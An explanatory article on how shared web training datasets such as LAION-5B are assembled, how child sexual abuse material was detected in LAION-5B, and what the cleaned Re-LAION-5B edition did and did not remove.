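# Shared Web Datasets for AI Training: Who Is Responsible for Their Contents, and How They Can Be Maintained and Recalled

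## What is a shared web corpus, and how does it reach models?

A web corpus is a large dataset collected automatically from public web pages to train AI models. Image generators are trained on captioned images, and language models are trained on text. Few groups have the resources to gather and clean billions of items, so many developers start from the same few published datasets. The best known for images are LAION-5B and DataComp CommonPool, and those for text include C4, The Pile and FineWeb. A dataset's curator is the person or group that selects and filters the raw web data, and its host is the platform from which others download it.

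Whatever a curator misses goes out to everyone who downloads the dataset. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, published LAION-5B in 2022 and withdrew it in December 2023, after the researcher David Thiel reported that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION released a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*). The withdrawal ended official distribution but left in place the copies that other people already held, and no one had an established duty to trace them.

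### From a web page to a model

Suppose a running club posts a photograph of one of its members at a finish line on a photo-sharing site. The page's HTML code contains the address of the image file and often a short description, called alt-text, which screen-reading software speaks aloud for blind visitors. Some weeks later, a crawler visits the page. It belongs to Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has archived samples of the public web since 2008. Common Crawl keeps the page's HTML but rarely any pictures (Baack, 2024, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*), so the photograph's address and alt-text enter the archive while the photograph stays on the site's server.

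Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of the web about once a month. The August 2026 snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed data (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Apart from fighting spam, the organisation does little to select pages by content. Its director told Baack that researchers who want to measure hate speech need it left in, and that classifying content is up to downstream users. The first real screening of the runner's photograph is therefore left to a dataset's curator.

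Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they did it. They searched Common Crawl's metadata for images with alt-text, and about 300 small cloud machines downloaded the pictures. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. Then they ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors, which point in similar directions when the text fits the picture. The measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

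cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The curators kept English pairs scoring at least 0.28 and other pairs scoring at least 0.26. This removed around 90% of the original 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion.

The CLIP threshold tests whether a caption matches its picture, not whether the picture is legal. Schuhmann and colleagues used a separate filter for illegal content, also built on CLIP's vectors, and warned that harmful images were likely to pass the automated filters of the time.

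LAION's *FAQ* explains that the organisation discarded all the photographs after the filtering. It published a link index, a dataset that lists web addresses and captions without the images. The finish-line photograph became one row in a table, with an identifier, the address, the caption, the picture's height and width, the CLIP similarity and two detector scores, one for watermarks and one for unsafe content.

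A developer who wants to train on the pictures runs a script that visits every address in the table and saves whatever the site serves that day. Links stop working and files change, so two developers can get different data. Training slightly changes the model's parameters in response to each picture and caption, and deleting the file afterwards does not undo that change.

CommonPool, an April 2023 follow-up to LAION-5B, used the same method with different filters. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, extracted about 88 billion candidate pairs from the snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. Filters for unsafe text and explicit images removed around 19%, leaving 13.6 billion. Removing near-copies of standard test images reduced this to 13.1 billion, from which they drew a random 12.8 billion.

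Gadre and colleagues discarded the explicit material their filters flagged, whereas LAION's curators mostly left potentially offensive images in and tagged them so that each user could decide whether to keep them. Gadre and colleagues also ran a face detector over CommonPool's images and published the position of each face. The download script blurs those areas by default, but Hong and colleagues point out that a user can switch the blurring off, and that the coordinates would help anyone who wanted to extract the faces. A curator who distributes only links can recommend a protection such as blurring but cannot enforce it, because users download the images from other sites.

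### Links and contents

The large text corpora, by contrast, contain the documents themselves, so someone who downloads one doesn't need to visit the sites they came from. Google built C4 in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot, and a year later the research group EleutherAI included a filtered portion of Common Crawl in The Pile. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the company's corpus of the same name contained 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 44 terabytes, from 96 snapshots when it was released. It has grown since, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it above 18.5 trillion tokens.

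This difference determines what a removal can achieve. If the photo-sharing site deletes the runner's picture, nobody can download it from that address later, even using an old copy of the table. If the curator deletes the row, users of the new table won't see the address, but the picture stays online and old copies of the table still link to it. Neither step removes copies of the picture that developers have already saved. LAION offers people in the EU a form for requests about personal data. Once it has verified a request, it removes the entry from the repositories it controls and from future releases. It says it cannot act on past releases that circulate by torrent, a method of sharing files directly between users' computers.

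Deleting a web page does not remove its text from a corpus that people have already downloaded. Someone has to find the passage and publish a new version of the corpus, and users have to replace their old copies. *DataComp-LM* (2024) prepares for this by matching each file in DCLM-Pool, its 340-terabyte text collection, to one of Common Crawl's, so that its curators can carry over any deletion Common Crawl makes. It is less clear how often such deletions happen. Common Crawl describes its raw archive files as "immutable once written", but *DataComp-LM* says the organisation honours deletion requests and periodically redacts its archives. *EngGPT2* (2026), in describing its training set, mentions that FineWeb-2, a multilingual companion to FineWeb, has an opt-out form for personal data.

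Text corpora are easier to inspect than link indexes. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index over 1.5 terabytes of a filtered FineWeb-2 and got every answer in under two seconds. Anyone inspecting a link index must either work from its captions and scores or fetch the images, and fetching them is legally dangerous when the suspected content is CSAM.

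### The parties along the way

Hong and colleagues distinguish eleven roles in the life of such a picture, building on a scheme by Khan and Hanna. The table applies these roles to the finish-line photograph.

| Stage | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Data subject | The runner |
| Internet | Data owner | The photographer, as holder of the copyright |
| Internet | Data uploader | The running club |
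| Internet | Site host | The photo-sharing site |
| Dataset | Web archiver | Common Crawl |
| Dataset | Curator | LAION, or the DataComp team |
| Dataset | Annotator | Whoever adds labels or scores; for CommonPool, the curators with automatic tools |
| Dataset | Distributor, or host | Hugging Face, for CommonPool |
| Usage | Dataset user | A company that downloads the pictures and trains a generator |
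| Usage | Model user | A person who types requests into the generator |
| Usage | Model subject | A person about whom a model makes a decision, such as a job applicant |

The site host stores the photograph and can delete it, while the host stores the dataset. One party can hold several roles. Hugging Face, for example, both curates and distributes FineWeb. The runner may know only the club and the site, and has no obvious way to learn that the other parties exist.

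Hong and colleagues picture the supply of web data as a funnel. One curator gathers material from a great many sites and distributes it to many dataset users and, through them, to model users. They conclude that governing the dataset may do more good than addressing each model's harms separately. The argument is strong for future downloads, because one correction by the curator reaches everyone who downloads the dataset later. It is much weaker for copies already made, and it assumes that a curator accepts the task.

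### How far the same data travels

According to Hugging Face figures cited by Hong and colleagues, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. The count covers CommonPool and its smaller subsets, and one team may download the same table repeatedly, so the number of separate users must be lower. We mostly don't know how they used the data. CommonPool's curators meant it for academic research, but its licence permits commercial use, and some people who posted questions on the project's code page said they were downloading it for a company.

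More is public about LAION-5B, which overlaps substantially with CommonPool because both come from Common Crawl. Hong and colleagues report that the developers of three image generators, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, disclosed training on subsets of it. Schuhmann and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion used the English portion, LAION-2B, along with selections of high-resolution and attractive images, and that Imagen used part of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller release. They also strongly recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models.

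Developers had good reasons to reuse shared web corpora, which could produce better models and make them easier to compare with earlier ones. Gadre and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 1.4 billion pairs selected from CommonPool, and it correctly classified 79.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test. OpenAI's own CLIP, trained with the same amount of computing on data the company never released, classified 75.5% correctly. Baack reports that BigScience, an open research collaboration that built a multilingual language model in 2021 and 2022, included filtered Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out would have risked invalidating comparisons with earlier models. A team that drops a widely used corpus for safety reasons therefore makes its model harder to compare with others.

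Many companies keep their training data secret, so the evidence on which public corpora are most used in 2026 comes from popularity counts and from papers that disclose their sources. For text, both suggest that FineWeb is. AI World's *What are the most popular open datasets?* (2025) listed the FineWeb datasets, Dolma, RedPajama and Wikipedia among the pre-training datasets that Hugging Face users had liked most. FineWeb was still among the most liked datasets in May 2026, when the platform passed one million datasets, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). Likes are weak evidence of use, but recent papers also support this ranking. *UltraX* (2026) calls FineWeb widely used and takes training text from it, from RedPajama-v2 and from FineWeb-ProX-Doc. The last is a derived dataset, meaning one made by filtering, extending or relabelling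 an earlier dataset. Through derived datasets, an error in FineWeb can reach developers who never downloaded it.

LAION's image data are still in use nearly three years after the withdrawal. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (October 2026) lists LAION-2B among its sources, along with COYO-700M, another large public collection. The developers may have used either the original edition of LAION-2B or the cleaned one, since the name alone does not distinguish them. Derived datasets also continue to appear. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, introduces a set of 19 million images from Re-LAION-5B with new captions.

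### Hashes, hash lists and unsafe scores

CSAM is imagery that depicts the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. It counts as "known" once a child-protection organisation, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, has identified and catalogued it. Because these organisations cannot hand out the images, they share hash lists, which are catalogues of fingerprints computed from the illegal files. A company can then compute the fingerprint of each file it holds and check it against the list without anyone having to look at the images.

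A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, is a fingerprint that matches only exact copies of a file. Even a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated hash. For example, the MD5 hash of "hello" begins 5d41402a, while that of "Hello" begins 8b1a9953. CommonPool's curators published a SHA-256 hash for every image so that users can detect whether a file has changed since the curators saw it. This strictness is a weakness when searching for illegal images. Resaving a JPEG photograph compresses it again and slightly alters many brightness values, which changes the hash even though no viewer would notice a difference.

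A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of what a picture looks like. The best-known example is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College. A much simpler scheme would shrink a picture to four squares and measure the brightness of each on a scale from 0 to 255. It would then write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. If the squares measure 200, 180, 60 and 40, the average is 120 and the fingerprint is 1100. After re-saving, they might measure 198, 181, 62 and 41, which changes the average to 120.5 but leaves the fingerprint the same. Practical systems record far more detail and accept a match when two fingerprints differ by less than a set amount. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches, and a heavy edit can defeat even a good perceptual hash.

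Neither kind of hash can find an image that no organisation has catalogued, so curators and investigators look for these images with classifiers, models that estimate what a picture shows from its content. One such model produces p_unsafe, the score in LAION's metadata that estimates, from 0 to 1, the probability that an image is sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. The score does not establish anyone's age or whether the image is illegal, and a low score does not guarantee that an image is safe. Schuhmann and colleagues cautioned against relying on such tags to produce a truly safe dataset. Their detector flagged 3% of the 5.85 billion images, or about 175 million, far too many for any team to examine by eye.

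## How was illegal material found in LAION-5B?

### Early warnings

People had raised concerns about LAION's data for more than two years before Thiel published his study. In August 2021 LAION released LAION-400M, with a website where anyone could search the images by text. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported that harmless searches on the site returned pornography and depictions of sexual violence.

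A faulty search tool could have produced such results by ranking explicit images too highly, so Birhane and colleagues also checked the dataset's table. They picked out every entry whose caption contained a given everyday word, then counted those with a term suggestive of pornography in the caption or the address. For one everyday word, 11,782 of 34,516 entries (34%) had such a term, yet LAION had tagged 9,327 of these as unlikely to be explicit. Word matching must have caught some harmless pictures, but a gap this large suggested that the tags missed many explicit images. Schuhmann and colleagues write that such findings led them to improve the tagging in LAION-5B. Google's developers also audited LAION-400M. They found pornography and racist slurs, and in 2022 Google decided not to release the image generator it had trained on the data, according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI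 image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*.

These audits dealt mainly with pornography and offensive stereotypes, but CSAM had also come up. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public Discord server how the organisation handled potentially illegal data. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to such an image might be illegal. He wrote that the team had tried to remove such links, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes the exchange. It also reports an August 2022 complaint on Hugging Face about a LAION-5B entry whose caption seemed to describe abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed the entry anyway because of the caption.

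A month after that reply, Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher's Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023) profiled LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, who ran the project with a small team of volunteers while working as a teacher. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), Schuhmann told Bloomberg that year that he knew of no CSAM in LAION-5B, though he had not reviewed the data in great depth.

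Thiel was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute that studied harmful uses of technology. He said in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that the study began in about September 2023, after an outside party told Stanford that it had found suspicious entries and could not get anyone to act. The outside party was probably Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had publicly criticised the seven-month delay. 404 Media names him as the source of a tip. When Thiel checked the suspicious entries against a catalogue of known CSAM, none of them matched.

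That result helps explain why earlier warnings had not been confirmed. People could point to alarming captions, but they had no lawful way to look at the pictures and check. Searching for CSAM is a federal crime in the United States, even for most researchers. After Champandard's posts, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent much time and energy looking for CSAM and had found none.

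### The filters LAION used

LAION had tried to keep illegal images out. Its withdrawal notice (LAION, 2023) refers readers to the filters described in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021). These filters used CLIP, the model that the curators also used to compare pictures with their captions.

The program compared each picture with a list of category words, some of them sexual. It tagged the picture as explicit if the two best-fitting categories were both sexual, as "unsure" if only one was, and as unlikely to be explicit if neither was. Among the pictures tagged explicit or unsure, it then discarded any whose caption contained words related to children or teenagers. It also compared the remaining pictures in these two groups with categories related to minors, and discarded any picture that had one of those categories among its two best fits.

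The first step was the weak point, because the caption check applied only to pictures already tagged explicit or unsure and could not stop an explicit picture that the tagger had missed. LAION's own test suggests that such misses were common. Among 3,456 samples, the team found 12 explicit pictures, of which the tagger had caught 4 and missed 8. It had also wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones. At that rate, the tagger would miss nearly a million explicit pictures in a dataset of 413 million, though eight cases are too few for a firm estimate. Schuhmann concluded that this was not an issue because explicit images were rare, at under 1%. Most explicit pictures are legal, but a filter that missed most of them in its own test offered little protection against the illegal ones.

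For LAION-5B, the curators added the classifier that produces the p_unsafe score. They trained an early version on about 682,000 images sorted into five classes, none of which concerned age. In a test, it recognised 96.45% of explicit images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of harmless ones. It found explicit images much better than the first tagger did, but LAION used the scores to label entries rather than remove them.

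Thiel gave LAION credit for trying but thought its methods were poor. He thought some of its category words made little sense, because "under age" is a legal concept that an image model has not learned to recognise, and people who post abuse images do not describe them in legal terms. His main criticism was that LAION had not consulted a child-safety organisation. He told Hendrix that with such help, LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset.

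He was right that LAION neglected the best available tool, hash lists, which it did use when it cleaned the dataset in 2024. But "every known example" is too strong, because a heavily edited copy can escape a perceptual hash. LAION would also have needed special access to check images fast enough. Thiel recalled that Microsoft's PhotoDNA service allowed him about five queries a second by default, and at that rate checking 5.85 billion images would take about 37 years.

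### How Thiel searched

Thiel (2023) needed to find illegal pictures without viewing or keeping them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* combined several methods, each of which could find pictures that the others would miss.

Thiel began with the entries most likely to be illegal, choosing them mainly by LAION's unsafe scores and partly by their captions. The Register reports that the study covered more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset. Thiel sent only the addresses of selected pictures to the PhotoDNA service, so the pictures never reached Stanford's computers. The service fetched each picture and compared its perceptual hash with those of known CSAM.

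He sent the addresses of the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which runs Canada's hotline for reporting online sexual exploitation and is legally allowed to view such material. C3P's staff confirmed the true matches, rejected the false ones and noted cases where they could not judge a person's age.

Each confirmed picture then served as the starting point for a similarity search. CLIP gives pictures of similar subjects similar vectors, and LAION had published the vectors for its images. A program can therefore use a k-nearest-neighbours query to list the entries whose vectors are closest to a confirmed picture's, without opening any image. Thiel wanted C3P to check the starting points first because a false match, such as a photograph of a toaster, would return more pictures of toasters.

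MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA first found 27 matches in one segment of the multilingual portion of LAION-5B. Similarity queries based on those 27 returned 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, bringing the segment's total to 115.

The 88 new matches included only 43 distinct pictures, because some appeared up to eight times. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit, cites an estimate that duplicates make up nearly 30% of the English portion of LAION's data, or about 700 million pairs.

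Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, to look for CSAM that no organisation had catalogued. The classifier estimates the probability that a picture is CSAM. He ran the unmatched pictures through it in a temporary cloud environment and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring ones to C3P.

The last method compared cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States, gave Thiel access to a database of hashes of known images, and he compared these with the hashes in LAION's metadata. This method can identify images that have since disappeared from the web because it doesn't require downloading them.

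### What the counts mean

The study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM. Outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. The other 2,218 had no outside confirmation but may still have been illegal. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, C3P confirmed matches "where possible".

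News reports gave different totals mainly because they counted different things. O'Brien and Hadero reported more than 3,200 suspected images, while Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) gave the validated figure as "over 1,000". The Observatory itself announced "hundreds" of known images, which left out pictures that C3P had verified but that were not in any catalogue. Some images were also repeated, so counting entries gives a higher total than counting distinct images.

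The 404 Media article gives the total of 3,226 but also mentions "at least 2,000" suspected entries. The lower figure may come from an earlier draft, because the reporter received the study before publication. Stanford's record for the report lists seven modifications after its release, six in December 2023 and the last in April 2024, so anyone quoting a figure should check which version it comes from.

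Thiel called his count a significant undercount. About 30% of the addresses he checked no longer worked, and PhotoDNA cannot examine a picture that is no longer available. If the dead links had contained CSAM at the same rate as the live ones, the true number for the entries he checked would be about 43% higher. Thiel expected the rate among dead links to be higher still, since websites have more reason to remove illegal pictures than ordinary ones. Hash lists are also incomplete, and classifiers make mistakes. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found, but he offered no calculation. LAION later argued for a much lower total.

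Most of the CSAM he found had an unsafe score above 0.9, but he had searched the highest-scoring entries first, so this pattern may partly reflect where he looked. The similarity queries reached some entries with lower scores, which makes the pattern more credible, but they don't show how much illegal material the classifier had rated as safe.

Many of the pictures were on ordinary websites, including large social media platforms. Thiel suggested that this was because platforms usually check pictures against hash lists at upload, so they can miss those uploaded before they introduced the check or before a child-protection organisation catalogued the image. A web crawl collects these old uploads along with new ones. Thiel recommended that platforms scan the pictures they already store.

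### The withdrawal and the dispute over disclosure

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and described the step as temporary and precautionary. The Register reports that LAION first announced the withdrawal as part of regular maintenance, without mentioning the study, and promised to return the datasets in the second half of January. It did not release the cleaned edition until the end of August.

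In a second notice, LAION acknowledged the press reports about Stanford's findings. It defended its filters as "rigorous" and said it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove suspected content. After speaking with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required the immediate deletion of the CSAM data. LAION later said it had taken down every accessible copy and derived dataset it knew of and had urged users to delete or clean their copies.

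The two sides largely agree on how LAION learned of the findings. When it announced the cleaned edition, LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of them from Bloomberg only one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or even months. It argued that security researchers normally warn an affected organisation first, so that it can remove the danger before the public hears of it. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before the release, and said he did not intend the study as "some kind of gotcha". Gizmodo reports that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy of the report, which is consistent with both accounts.

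LAION has a good case that Stanford should have warned it sooner. Anyone who downloaded the dataset that autumn received links that Stanford already had reason to think were illegal. LAION withdrew everything within a day of hearing the news, so it might well have done so earlier if Stanford had told it privately. Stanford did report the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which could try to get the pictures removed from the web. Removing them would reduce the harm from later downloads, but the links remained in the dataset.

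The earlier complaints weaken LAION's case but don't refute it. Schuhmann and colleagues had invited users to report harmful content and promised to remove specific samples on request, yet LAION took seven months to answer a complaint made in August 2022. Anyone who had seen this could reasonably doubt that another private message would achieve much. But that complaint concerned one suspicious caption, whereas by the end of 2023 Stanford had confirmed matches and the backing of a child-protection organisation. LAION had never received evidence of that kind, and it responded quickly in December when press coverage was imminent, so we can't tell how it would have treated the same evidence in private. The slow handling of complaints explains why someone took the matter to Stanford, but it is a much weaker reason for not telling LAION once C3P had confirmed the first matches.

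## How was LAION-5B cleaned, and what did the cleaning leave?

### A change log that lists the links

After withdrawing LAION-5B, LAION had to remove the illegal links without revealing them to the public. Thiel told Hendrix that he had at first expected finding and deleting the links to solve the problem. But curators keep these datasets in Git, a system that records every change to a set of files. Deleting a few thousand links would therefore add a list of addresses for CSAM to the public change log. Thiel wasn't sure whether publishing such a list was legal.

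Erasing the log would not help, because anyone who had downloaded the old table could compare it with the new one. If the new table left out only the illegal links, the diff, which is the list of entries that differ between the two, would be a list of those links.

Thiel concluded that curators would have to change such datasets much more heavily, for example by removing all explicit material, all images of children, or the work of artists who had opted out. The cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, goes some way towards this. LAION says it removed about 65 million entries, of which 2,236, or about one in 29,000, were links that matched lists of suspected CSAM.

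A laboratory that still has the old table can compare it with the new one and delete every entry that the new one lacks, along with any pictures it saved from those addresses. It doesn't have to download the whole dataset again, and it never learns which of the deleted entries were illegal. It loses about 1.1% of the data, nearly all of it legal, but LAION considered this too little to affect research.

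The method suits a link index because the pictures are scattered among the people who downloaded them. The Stanford Internet Observatory had warned that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data, and a safe diff lets each holder clean their own copy. LAION suggested similarly mixing the hashes of illegal files with a vast number of irrelevant ones, so that more curators could use the hash lists.

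### From hash lists to two editions

LAION had computed exact fingerprints (hashes) of the images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare these with hash lists without opening any links. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and C3P supplied MD5 hashes, and Thiel supplied SHA hashes from his own work.

| Date in 2024 | Supplier | Fingerprints | Matching links |
|---|---|---|---|
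| 22 February | IWF | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | IWF, with a longer list | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The two organisations' lists contained 16.2 million fingerprints in total. Of the IWF's 18 matches, 17 came from hashes of images and one from a hash of a web address. The matches from C3P, the IWF and Thiel add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than LAION's total of 2,236, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION says the 2,236 include all 1,008 instances that outside organisations validated in Thiel's study.

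Hash lists cannot find pictures that nobody has catalogued, so LAION also filtered by unsafe score and published two editions. For the research edition, it dropped entries that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious text, judged by keywords that child-protection organisations had recommended. For the stricter edition, called research-safe, it dropped all entries scoring above 0.45 to remove most sexually explicit images. Users of either edition must state an affiliation and accept conditions of use. As with the original, LAION recommends both for research only.

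*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method works in practice. It describes a collection of 103.8 million images built partly from the English portion of LAION-5B. Aubin and colleagues kept only the LAION images that also appear in the research-safe edition, which removed 1.29 million from their pool. Three classifiers for explicit content then flagged another 1.19 million. The 1.19 million does not measure what LAION's filters missed, because the pool also contained images from other sources and Aubin and colleagues discarded an image if even one classifier flagged it.

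Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements when the new edition came out, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But the research edition still falls well short of the change he had called for. It has about 170 million more entries than the research-safe edition, most of them presumably explicit, and neither edition excludes ordinary pictures of children.

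### Photographs of identifiable children

Some of the links LAION removed led to legal pictures. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch had found photographs of children in the dataset, some with details that made the children easy to trace. By LAION's count, she reported 399 links in two batches. LAION found private information in only some of them, but removed every link that matched her collection. Those entries are mixed in with the suspected CSAM, so the diff does not single out the children's photographs either.

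Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the photographs it had reported were gone from the new edition. It put the number of children in them at 720 (362 Australian and 358 Brazilian). A photograph can show several children, which may partly explain why there were more children than the 399 links.

Human Rights Watch had reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset, and reported 399 links to photographs of identifiable Australian or Brazilian children. That is at least one entry in fifteen, which is not believable as a rate for the whole dataset. The organisation must have looked where such photographs were likely, so nobody can scale its count up to a total, though it is safe to assume that many more remain. No child-protection organisation keeps a catalogue of ordinary family photographs, so LAION had nothing to match the other entries against, and a family's picture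 stays in the dataset until someone recognises it and reports the link.

### The missing 258 million entries

LAION-5B had 5.85 billion entries, while LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167. The difference is about 323 million, five times the 65 million that LAION says it removed. The Re-LAION-5B figure must refer to the research edition, because the three parts listed on LAION's Hugging Face page for that edition add up to 5.52 billion, while those listed for the research-safe edition add up to only 5.35 billion.

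The 65 million figure is probably an estimate. LAION reports removing 22.42 million entries from the English portion, which it calls 1.121% of 2 billion, and 1.121% of 5.8 billion is 65 million. LAION seems to have counted the English removals and scaled them up. But the English portion shrank by about 160 million entries, far more than 22.42 million. Schuhmann and colleagues put it at 2.32 billion entries in 2022, and its research edition has 2.16 billion.

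The number of entries removed for the research-safe edition is also unclear. LAION says that the stricter threshold "leads to removal" of 176 million entries from the original, including 60.88 million English ones. But the English portions of the two cleaned editions differ by about 60 million entries, so the 176 million appears to be a further removal on top of the first, not the total for the research-safe edition.

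LAION does not explain the remaining 258 million. It might have removed some of the estimated 700 million duplicates, but it does not mention them in its account of the cleaning, and removing all of them would have shrunk the dataset much more.

Dead links are a more likely explanation. LAION finished collecting in 2022 and computed its fingerprints in early 2023. By then some pictures had disappeared from the web and could not be fingerprinted. LAION may have dropped these entries because it could not check them, which would fit its assurance that the new edition contains only entries checked against the lists.

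The *MONET* figures give this explanation some support. The research-safe edition lacks about 9% of the original English entries. If the missing entries had been spread evenly, Aubin and colleagues would have lost about 9% of their LAION images when they applied the filter. They lost less than 3%, since at least 46.3 million remained. Apparently, they had never had pictures for most of the missing entries. However, they had also selected for large, attractive images, which could explain some of the difference.

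If the missing entries are mostly dead links, dropping them was cautious and researchers lost little. But a laboratory that applies the diff may delete about 5.5% of its entries, not the 1.1% LAION announced. The larger number of removals also makes the matched links harder to find, since they are only about one in 145,000 of the removed entries.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners in July 2024. It argues that the 16.2 million hashes covered everything the IWF and C3P knew of. It also argues that many of the matched links must be dead, because organisations that know of an illegal picture try to get it taken down. It subtracts the 1,008 live instances that outside organisations had validated for Thiel and concludes that the other 1,228 were very likely dead. It therefore says its count "clearly refutes"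 claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links.

LAION is probably right that many of the links were dead, since many of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked either. But the subtraction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Thiel had scanned only a tiny part of the dataset. He told Hendrix that his team was working on hundreds of thousands of images, out of 5.85 billion entries, so he could have missed live links outside his selection. A count of live links is also a poor measure of what users have on their disks, because someone who downloaded the pictures in 2022 may have saved files that vanished from the web a year later.

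A more serious problem with the matching is that the 16.2 million hashes alone would have missed nearly half of the links LAION eventually removed. By LAION's own numbers, C3P's and the IWF's lists produced at most 1,147 distinct matches between them (1,129 plus 18), so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links must have come from Thiel's fingerprints alone.

This is probably because Thiel had also used PhotoDNA and a classifier, which can find altered or uncatalogued pictures that an MD5 hash misses. LAION did not search the rest of the dataset in this way. Thiel had started with the entries most likely to be illegal, so the rest should contain far less illegal material, but there is no reason to think it contains none.

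Altered copies are common on the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary pictures from a 2018 dataset with the files at the same addresses five years later. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Copies that different people resize and repost on different sites are likely to vary at least as much, so a list of exact hashes may catch only a minority of them.

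Thiel supplied 3,114 fingerprints, but they produced only 1,714 matches, and LAION does not say what the unmatched ones were. The number of fingerprints he supplied is close to the 3,226 suspected instances in his study, so they may be mostly of the same images. In that case, at least 1,400 fingerprints of suspected images had no match in LAION's records, perhaps because the files changed between LAION's hashing in early 2023 and Stanford's work that autumn. The entries for those images could then still be in the cleaned dataset, unless the filters removed them for other reasons.

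The result also depends heavily on which list a curator uses. C3P's list produced one match for every 12,400 hashes, while the IWF's longer list produced one for every 122,000. Given this difference, a third list might well have added more matches. NCMEC's database, which Thiel had used, is not among the lists LAION says it received directly.

Only the filters could catch illegal images that were on no list. LAION says it chose a threshold of 0.95 because no matched image had scored lower, but its log records that Thiel sent hashes for 92 samples below 0.95. LAION could use the hashes to remove those samples, but an unlisted image with a similar score would have stayed in the research edition, as would a higher-scoring one with an innocent caption. The research-safe edition is the better choice for anyone worried about such images, though it can still contain any illegal image that the classifier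 scored below 0.45.

The figure of 2,236 is best understood as the number of links these lists could catch. It includes dead links and perhaps some false alarms, and it leaves out an unknown number of altered or uncatalogued images. The figure is evidence against very high estimates, because a dataset with hundreds of thousands of illegal links would probably have produced many more matches with 14 million hashes. But it does not settle the dispute between LAION and Thiel, who had guessed that the true total was two to five times what he had found. Applied to his 1,008 validated instances, that guess gives a range of about 2,000 to 5,000, which includes LAION's count.

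### No later revision

Child-protection organisations keep cataloguing new images, so a dataset that was clean by their 2024 lists may not be clean by today's. LAION describes Re-LAION-5B as free of links known to its partners "as of July 2024", but the last new hashes in its log are from 24 April. According to Hugging Face, the research edition's files last changed on 5 June, nearly three months before the announcement. The research-safe files date from 2 and 3 July, and LAION's page for them showed no later changes as of April 2026. The more recent date of October 2025 is for the page that groups the files together.

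LAION has meanwhile worked on other datasets. LAION's *Open by default* lists a video dataset with 1.3 billion addresses collected from Common Crawl.

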